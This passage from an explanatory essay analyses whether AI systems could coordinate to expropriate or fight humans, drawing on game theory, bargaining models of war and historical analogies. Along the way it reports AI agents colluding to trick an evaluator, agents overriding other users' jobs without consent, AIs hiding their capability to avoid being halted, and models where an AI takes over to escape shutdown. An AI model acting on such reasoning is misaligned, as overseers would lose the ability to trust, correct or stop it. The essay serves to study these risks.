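| CooperateBot | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot with the example of someone who has a cold. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. Even so, nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by infecting their friends.

Humans might be in CooperateBot's position. People who can't read an AI's code can't make their behaviour depend on what the code will do. If they would keep working and obeying the law whatever the AIs decided, a program like PrudentBot would take advantage of them. They could still strike or fight back once AIs started robbing them, but this would deter AIs only if it hurt the AIs.

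### How reliable does inspection have to be?

Agreements of this kind require each side to know what program the other is really running. Barasz and colleagues call their setting artificial because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and add that the computations might take too long to be feasible. They do not conclude that intelligent, rational agents will always cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

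They also find it harder to imagine three agents agreeing on how to divide a fixed prize, which could be human property. Suppose three AIs plan to split 30 units equally, and any two of them are strong enough to take it all. Two could drop the third and take 15 each. The excluded AI could then offer one of them 20 and keep 10. Whatever the split, some pair can do better by changing it, and the AIs can't learn which split to settle on by reading each other's code. They might avoid the problem by adopting a simple convention, such as equal shares.

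Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study programs that have only partial information about each other. They prove that program equilibrium adds nothing if both players can always change what their programs do without the other noticing, so both defect in the prisoner's dilemma. An AI that can recognise tests has this ability, because it can behave well in every test and defect outside them. In the paper's experiments with eight programs, greater transparency generally led to more cooperation.

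The more an AI could gain by cheating, the more reliable inspection would have to be. Suppose an AI that plans to cheat is caught with probability t, in which case the other AI defects too. With the payoffs above, the cheater's expected payoff is 5 − 4t. Cooperation is worth 3, so it is the better choice if t is above 50%. But if a successful cheater could take everything its partner owned, worth 1,000, t would have to be above 99.8%. AIs that trusted each other with small trades might therefore still be afraid to plan a conquest together.

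Until recently, programs were poor at analysing each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which entrants could see their opponents' source code, but analysing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models have since become much better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with random strings.

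Those strategies were programs that people had written. A modern AI's goals are spread across an enormous number of weights, which are much harder to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could redesign themselves to be easy for other AIs to read, or that two AIs could jointly supervise the building of a third that both trusted. They think humans could do neither, because people could not design a trustworthy mind at that level or recognise a design that would cheat them. Even the AIs would need physical inspections as well as mathematics to make sure that the code they had inspected was the code in control, with no hidden copy running somewhere else.

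Inspection could protect humans too. An AI could refuse to cooperate with any program that would rob humans, and if enough AIs did this, robbing humans would be a mistake. But an AI indifferent to humans would adopt this policy only if it gained something, and reliable inspection might remove its main reason, the risk of being robbed next. Suppose an AI owns 100 and could gain 10 from a robbery. If taking part raised its own risk of being robbed of everything by 20 percentage points, it would expect to lose 20. If it could verify that its partners would almost never rob another AI, and the increase fell to one point, it would expect to lose only 1, less than the 10 it would gain.

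### Could AIs represent humans?

Roko expects people to have "guardian angel" AIs that act for them, much as lawyers and financial advisers do now. In principle, these AIs could read each other's code and join agreements for their clients.

Shlegeris also objects that this would stop working once AIs were wildly superintelligent. People could not understand the AIs' actions or their consequences, even with help from other AIs, because they would not know which AIs to trust. Suppose two AI advisers agree about everything that will happen in the next three months but disagree about which policy will leave humans in control in five years. If their reasons rest on experience that no human could follow, people have no good way to choose between them.

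Roko answered that advisers would build up track records, and that people could eventually check most claims. This works well for advice that people take repeatedly, such as how to invest, but much less well for a decision they can make only once, such as whether to hand over control of an army, because a treacherous adviser has a strong incentive to be accurate until then.

He also suggested having several guardians watch each other, with rewards for proving that another had betrayed its client and punishments for keeping quiet. By his own account, this keeps people safe only while the guardians find it hard to coordinate. The better AIs become at verifying each other's promises, the easier it would be for guardians to agree to keep quiet.

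### Which weak groups keep their property?

American slavery shows that a strict property system can exclude a large part of the population for generations. One of Roko's critics thinks that groups tend to write property law in their own favour when they have enough force to do it and a clear marker that lets them combine against outsiders without turning on each other. In America, race was that marker, and the difference between AIs and humans would be at least as clear.

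The partition of Africa resembles the AI pact most closely. European states were rivals with good reason to fear each other's armies, but they negotiated over which of them would take which territory, with little regard for the people who lived there. They could take African land and still recognise property at home.

People sometimes deny rights to those they care about. Under coverture, a doctrine of English and American law, a married woman lost most control of her property to her husband. The doctrine lasted for centuries even though husbands lived with the women it disadvantaged. Similarly, AIs that care about humans a little might not respect their rights.

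People can also lose property without leaving the legal system. Between about 1760 and 1830, Parliament passed many acts that enclosed English common land, ending villagers' rights to use it. Under Roko's post, a defender of enclosure pointed out that farming became more productive and that living standards later rose for every class. A critic replied that this did not help the villagers, most of whom remained poor and landless for life. AIs with political power might similarly tax land so heavily that humans could not afford to live on it. Roko thinks AIs would hesitate because others could use the same tactic against them, but a tax on farmland would hardly affect agents that don't eat.

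Pensioners are the standard example on the other side. Young people expect to grow old themselves, care about their parents, and would have trouble organising a mass robbery. One critic thinks only the last of these might restrain AIs, and not for long. Disabled people are safer for similar reasons, because anyone can become disabled and many disabled people have relatives who would defend them. When the Nazis began killing disabled people, families and clergy protested. The regime officially stopped the programme in 1941 but went on killing in secret.

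The table compares these groups, along with farm animals and the Amish, a small religious community in North America that avoids much modern technology and refuses to fight.

| Group | Did those in power expect to join it? | Did they have close ties to its members? | Position of its property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved Americans | No | Few acknowledged any | None in law |
| Wives under coverture | No | Nearly all | Mostly under the husband's control |
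| Colonised Africans | No | Few | Often seized |
| English commoners | Seldom | Some | Many common rights ended by law |
| Farm animals | No | Few | None in law |
| Pensioners | Yes | Nearly all | Generally secure |
| Disabled people | Some did | Many | Generally secure today |
| Amish | No | Few | Generally secure |

A group seems to be safer when outsiders expect to join it than when they have close ties to it, but the Amish are an exception. They are few and easy to identify, and hardly any outsiders expect to become Amish. Roko cites them as evidence that a majority won't necessarily rob a minority, even when it could gain by doing so. The Amish benefit from general laws on property and religious freedom, and robbing them would alarm other religious minorities. But they also run productive farms and have many sympathisers, so their case doesn't show what would happen to a group that nobody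 needed or liked.

Guive Assadi in effect compares humans to pensioners when he argues that AIs will fear becoming obsolete themselves. The comparison works only if AIs think of humans as owners who no longer work. If AIs think of humans as a different kind of being, humans are more like the Africans whose land the European powers divided up.

### Would a gradual transition make exclusion harder?

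Roko accepts that AIs might adopt a property system that treated humans like farm animals, but he doubts that they could easily move to one from the current system. AIs that enter the economy step by step will use human money, contracts and courts, and he expects a new property system to include as many owners as possible so that it can spread, as Bitcoin did. By the time AIs are powerful, their property may be thoroughly mixed with human property.

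Suppose humans own land worth 150 and owe 50 to AI lenders, with the land as security. If other AIs seize the land and cancel the debt, they gain 150 and the lenders lose 50. The lenders therefore have a reason to defend the humans' title. But the AIs seizing the land could offer the lenders 60 to stand aside and still keep 90. Shared property therefore deters AIs from seizing what humans own only if the AIs can't agree on compensation, and reliable inspection would make that deal easier too. The protection also fades as humans pay off their loans and old leases run out.

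He compares a conspiracy of AIs to one of lawyers and accountants, who write everyone's contracts and could in theory use them to take everything. In practice they settle for high fees and some protection from competition, because that is far safer and easier to organise. A critic answered that lawyers would be more dangerous if they greatly outnumbered everyone else, thought faster and had military supremacy.

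Roko also pointed out that lawyers don't conspire against green-eyed people whose names begin with A. His critic replied that such a conspiracy would be unnatural, whereas "AIs against humans" is a natural focal point, an option each AI would expect the others to choose without discussing it. This answers the eye-colour example well, but it is weaker against the broader point that lawyers are also an obvious group and still charge fees rather than conspire against everyone else.

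He concludes that people should let AI spread widely through the economy, and that slowing it down or concentrating it in a few hands would make a later break easier. That advice depends on the AIs having different interests. If Shlegeris is right that most of them might be copies of a few scheming models, spreading them widely would put more of the economy under the control of the same few agents.

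### How well do AI agents coordinate now?

AI agents have already worked together against human wishes. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of incidents involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents cooperated to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. This resembles Shlegeris's worry more than a negotiated pact, because the agents shared an aim.

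But agents that think alike don't always coordinate well. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a route-choice experiment in which agents running on the same model reacted alike to a shared warning about other drivers. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, but none of the agents did.

Agents that share a goal can also neglect it in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less per patient, but no program could do both. With the most capable model,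 Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs.

The gap did not consistently grow with capability. In another task, the agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation while attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. On the sepsis task, most of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety specification.

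These results are only weak evidence against a pact among AIs, because the teams failed at a duty people had given them and had no reward to share. The results may be more worrying for humans who hope other AIs will defend them. Even without an agreement to exclude humans, an AI economy could leave a robbery unpunished if every AI that noticed it left the response to someone else.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents whose users wanted different things. It ran five models through 77 scenarios in which several people shared a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In some runs a single coordinator served everyone, and in others each person had a separate agent. The coordinator generally did better. With a shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible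 result, compared with 64% for a coordinator and 7% for teams that could not communicate.

Larger teams did worse partly because a smaller share of their members did anything. The share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so leaving other users' jobs alone may have lowered the group's score. An AI judge decided whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its decisions against human judgments.

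Simple rules sometimes helped a lot. In one set of scenarios, agents arranging a shared meal or booking often completed it before reading what other users had asked for. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 attempts without changing anything, about 46% succeeded. When the software blocked each agent from completing the order until it had read its messages, 73% succeeded. Current agents needed people to design that rule, but superintelligences could presumably design their own, including rules for dividing human property among themselves.

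## Why might a fight break out even when it costs both sides more than it gains?

Two sides can fight even when both would lose by it, because they disagree about who would win or because one of them would break any deal once it had grown stronger. The protected systems argument leaves out these cases because it assumes that agents avoid attacks that would lose them more than they gain. Political scientists developed this explanation for wars between states, and several writers have since applied it to humans and AIs. It also helps explain how AIs could end up fighting each other, which Paul Christiano thinks is the most likely way for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

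### Why there is usually a deal better than war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon writes that the central puzzle about war is that wars are costly but keep happening. He imagines two people who can share $100 if they agree on a split. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

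More generally, suppose an AI would win a war against humans with probability p, and the war would cost the AI a and humans h, measured as shares of the prize. War is then worth p − a to the AI and 1 − p − h to humans. Both do better with a deal if the AI's share, x, satisfies

p − a < x < p + h

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is a + h, the total cost of the war, so a higher breach cost leaves more room for a deal.

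Both sides can prefer a deal to war even when the AI would gain by attacking. If p, the AI's chance of winning, is 0.9 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, the AI expects 0.8 from war and humans expect nothing. A deal that gave the AI 0.85 and humans 0.15 would be better for both. Such a deal may still be very bad for humans. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which for humans could be less than they had before AI existed.

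Fearon gives three reasons why rational sides might fail to reach a deal: private information, commitment problems and stakes that can't be divided. He finds the last one least convincing. For example, the Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, but in principle the candidates could have taken turns. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible stakes never explain a war by themselves. The two sides could avoid the losses of fighting by drawing lots with the same odds as the war. If they don't, it is because the loser might fight anyway, which is a commitment problem.

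### Bluffing about strength

If both people in the $100 example were certain of winning, each would value the fight at $80 and no split could satisfy them both. Fearon finds similarly incompatible expectations before the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and a plan of attack, but could not prove its strength to the Russians without revealing the plan.

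A side that knows it may be misjudging its opponent's strength can still have good reason to risk war. Suppose humans and an AI are dividing a prize of 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Humans don't know whether the AI is weak, with a 30% chance of winning, or strong, with a 70% chance. A weak AI will accept 20 and a strong one will accept 60. If humans offer 60, they avoid war and keep 40. If they offer 20, they keep 80 when the AI is weak, but a strong AI fights and humans end up with 20 on average. The low offer is better for humans as long as they think the AI is less than two-thirds likely to be strong.

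A strong AI could tell humans that it was strong, but a weak one would have reason to say the same thing. Current models can already reason about such signalling. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played opposing states in simulated nuclear crises. Gemini used unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, Claude in 14% and GPT-5.2 in none. Gemini also kept its public fervour separate from its private calculations. Simulated crises encourage bluffing, so these results are better evidence of whether models can bluff than of whether they would when the stakes are real.

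### When power is about to shift

Commitment problems can cause a war even if both sides know everything about each other. Suppose humans and an AI divide a prize of 100 now and another prize of 100 later. They can fight once, at a cost of 10 each, and the winner takes every prize from then on. The AI would win a fight now with probability 0.3 and a fight later with probability 0.9.

| | Humans get | AI gets |
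|---|---|---|
| War now, for both prizes | 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 | 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 |
| War later, for the second prize only | 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 | 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 |
| Peace, with the whole first prize going to humans | At most 100 + 20 = 120 | At least 0 + 80 = 80 |

The AI will accept no less than 80 later, because it could get that much by fighting. Humans can therefore expect at most 20 from the second prize. Even if the AI gives up the whole first prize, peace is worth at most 120 to humans, and war now is worth 130, so they attack.

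Both sides would be better off if humans took 100 now and 40 later, leaving the AI with 60. But the AI would have no reason to honour that deal once it could get 80 by fighting, and humans know this. Under Powell's general condition for such failures, war follows when the rising side's fallback grows by more than a war would waste. Here the AI's fallback rises from 50 to 80, while a war wastes 20.

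Humans could accept peace if the AI's later chance of winning were below 0.8, or if war cost each side more than 15. A high breach cost therefore helps to keep the peace, but in this example it has to deter the humans rather than the AI. Fearon stresses that a declining side may fight even if it doesn't fear a later attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept once it is weaker.

An AI that foresees the attack may strike first. If striking first raised its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.4, the war would be worth 70 to it instead of 50. It might do even better by hiding how strong it will become. Humans who thought its chance would stay at 0.3 would accept 70 now and expect another 70 later, since that total of 140 is more than the 130 they would expect from war. The AI would collect 30 now and could demand at least 80 later, for a total of at least 110.

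An AI doesn't need hostile goals to have a motive to hide its capability. Mohseni models humans who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such AIs are not too common and don't have to give up too much to hide, all of them hide, including those that share human values. An AI gains by hiding if it gives up less than (1 − η)V to do so, where V is the value of being able to continue and η is the chance that a test detects the concealment. If V is 60 and tests catch a quarter of the AIs that hide, an AI will hide if that means giving up less than 45. Mohseni therefore warns against deciding whether to halt an AI based only on its capability.

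The risk of being shut down can also lead an AI to attack. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026), an AI collects a reward at every step unless humans shut it down, and it can end that risk by taking over, which means giving up some reward once. If it values each step's reward at 99% of the one before and the risk of shutdown is 1% per step, a takeover is worthwhile if it uses up less than about 49 steps' reward. If the risk is 0.1%, the limit falls to about 8. Humans who see the danger have more reason to shut the AI down, which gives it more reason to attack. But Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds and leaves out bargaining, so the model overstates the incentive for an AI that might lose.

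Human states could go to war over AI before any AI system starts a fight. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts earlier models by Fearon and Powell to a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. Its rival doesn't know whether that state would respect other states' sovereignty afterwards, and may attack to prevent it from gaining the advantage. A state that intends to show restraint therefore has to prove it in advance, in a way that a state planning conquest would not copy.

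### Goldstein's forecast and remedies

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He considers AIs with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours, and argues that the usual causes of war would be especially strong between them and humans. He does not extend the argument to far stronger AIs, because they might lose as little by fighting humans as a person loses by stepping on an ant hill.

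He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test does not show how likely it is to win a war, and there are no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from. AIs may also analyse evidence differently from people. Some human leaders may assume that AIs will always be obedient tools and so see no need to bargain.

Goldstein expects power to shift quickly, as developers train AIs with more data and computing power and AIs help to build their successors. Sudden jumps are particularly dangerous, because two sides can more easily adjust a bargain to gradual change. Some of what they would bargain over would also shift power. Letting an AI improve itself a little makes it a little stronger, and accepting an off-switch makes it weaker. He sees no obvious compromise on either issue.

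Once a war had started, it might be hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes spared each other's cities or avoided certain weapons because each side could see an equivalent limit for the other to respect. AIs may have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may be inside human cities. In Goldstein's illustrative game, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side fights without limits, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back too.

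Fearon doubts that a few states would have much trouble with a game like this, because they could talk to each other. Humans and AIs could talk too, but they would still need to find limits that were meaningful to both.

Goldstein proposes remedies for each cause:

- To reduce disagreement about who would win, people could test AI capabilities better, study how AIs reach their decisions, run war games and build AIs that analyse information as humans do.
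- To slow shifts in power, they could cap the growth of AI capabilities and stop AIs from improving other AIs.
- To make limits on war easier to agree on, they could separate military from civilian AIs, give AIs a territory such as Antarctica, or publish a "price list" that matches each human city with a computing cluster.
- To make peace more valuable, they could trade with AIs and give them property rights, as he and Salib also propose. They could also bring AIs into democratic states or help them found one, since democracies almost never fight each other.
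- To make an AI uprising harder to organise, they could build AIs that think in different ways and encourage loyalty to existing states.

The caps address the most serious problem, because they would prevent the shift that makes a deal impossible. Better tests would help against bluffing, but in the two-prize example both sides know the odds exactly and fight anyway. A test that revealed the coming shift might start the war. Some of the other remedies could conflict. AIs that all reasoned like humans would understand each other more easily, and a territory of their own could make them harder to defeat. According to Fearon, Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more.

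*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin landed heads.

### Why a few days could matter

Christiano fears war between AIs because one AI could gain much more by getting ahead of its rivals than all of them could gain by growing faster together. If the whole AI economy reaches the same size a couple of days sooner, it ends up with hardly any more resources in the long run. But an AI that gets a couple of days ahead of its rivals may end up with a much larger share of those resources.

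Suppose two AIs are equally strong, their industries double every week, and one of them pauses for a week to move people to safety. Its rival then has twice as much industry. If each puts everything into a fight, the ratio formula used earlier gives the AI that paused a 33% chance of winning at m = 1 and an 11% chance at m = 3, down from 50%. If both had paused, neither would have fallen behind, and they would have lost only about one part in 520 billion of what they could reach, based on the earlier illustration of a shrinking universe.

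An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for humans would agree to the joint pause, but it would not pause alone and lose at least 17 percentage points. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes this as a case where caring slightly about humans doesn't save them. It arises only if the AIs cannot coordinate and the race is so close that any AI sparing humans alone would lose a substantial share of the resources. He adds that even if most AIs don't want to expand quickly, those that do will go ahead unless the others make a deal with them or fight them.

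Soares, replying to Christiano, said he did not expect long fights over resources. He thinks a single AI could probably gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would end the contest early and leave humans facing the dangers of a lone superintelligence instead.

AIs that could inspect each other might agree not to race, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* warns that strategic pressure early in their development could still lead to fighting. An AI in a close race may not have time to arrange inspections, or may fear that an inspection would reveal a weakness.

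The ability to make binding commitments can also cause fights. If two AIs each bind themselves to demand 60% of a prize before learning what the other has demanded, they have to fight. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that AIs could help resolve conflicts by monitoring agreements or acting as mediators, but might also create more complex conflicts. It compares AIs to adults, who can stop children from fighting but still fight among themselves.

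Rivals at peace may have to keep arming indefinitely, a loss that *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* attributes to the lack of enforceable commitments. Powell shows that this expense can cause a war. Suppose two AIs split an income of 100 a year equally, and each spends 10 of its 50 on weapons. If they value next year's income at 95% of this year's, a permanent armed peace is worth 800 to each. Now suppose each has an even chance of winning a war that would cost each of them 100 and give the winner the whole income, with no further need for weapons. Going to war would then be worth 900 to each. Disarming together would be worth 1,000 to each, but neither can be sure that the other has disarmed.

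### AIs that might lose

Christiano worries that a weak AI would kill people to win a conflict. It might threaten to kill large numbers of people to make governments back down, and then carry out the threat. It might also kill people because it had no other way to make them harmless.

Suppose that killing most people would halve an AI's chance of failure. If that chance were 40%, the AI would gain 20 percentage points, which would far outweigh a slight wish to keep humans alive. If it were one in ten billion, the AI would gain only one part in 20 billion. An AI willing to give up a billionth for humans would forgo that gain.

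Greenblatt likewise expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people. Failed takeovers could also kill many, and having more rogue AIs makes it more likely that one of them would benefit from something like a pandemic. But a weak AI may need human allies for a while, which would give it a reason to kill fewer people.

### When rivalry protects humans and when it kills them

Rivalry is most likely to protect humans when several AIs have similar power, none can win quickly, and humans can still help one side against another. An AI that attacked people would then risk driving them to its rivals, and each AI would have a reason to expose a rival's plot against them. Slow growth also helps, because an AI then loses little by stopping to protect people.

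This protection weakens as humans contribute less. Mohseni finds that competition between AIs for human partners can raise the human share only up to the value humans add. If an AI could produce 90% as much without people, competition could not raise the human share above 10%.

Rivalry is most dangerous to humans when AI industries grow fast, the first to strike has a large advantage, and the AIs can't verify each other's promises. Humans may then be in the way of both sides even if neither wants to harm them. An AI might seize farmland for factories or power stations, or bomb a city to destroy its data centres. Biological weapons would be especially tempting against a rival that depended on human workers, because such weapons might not hurt the attacker.

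Humans could still be in danger even with AIs on their side. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* discusses Christiano's suggestion that AIs that share human goals could compete for power as effectively as rogue ones. The fight might still tear the Earth apart, and in the worst case the friendly AIs would have to put humans "on ice". People would depend on those AIs to win the war and then revive them.
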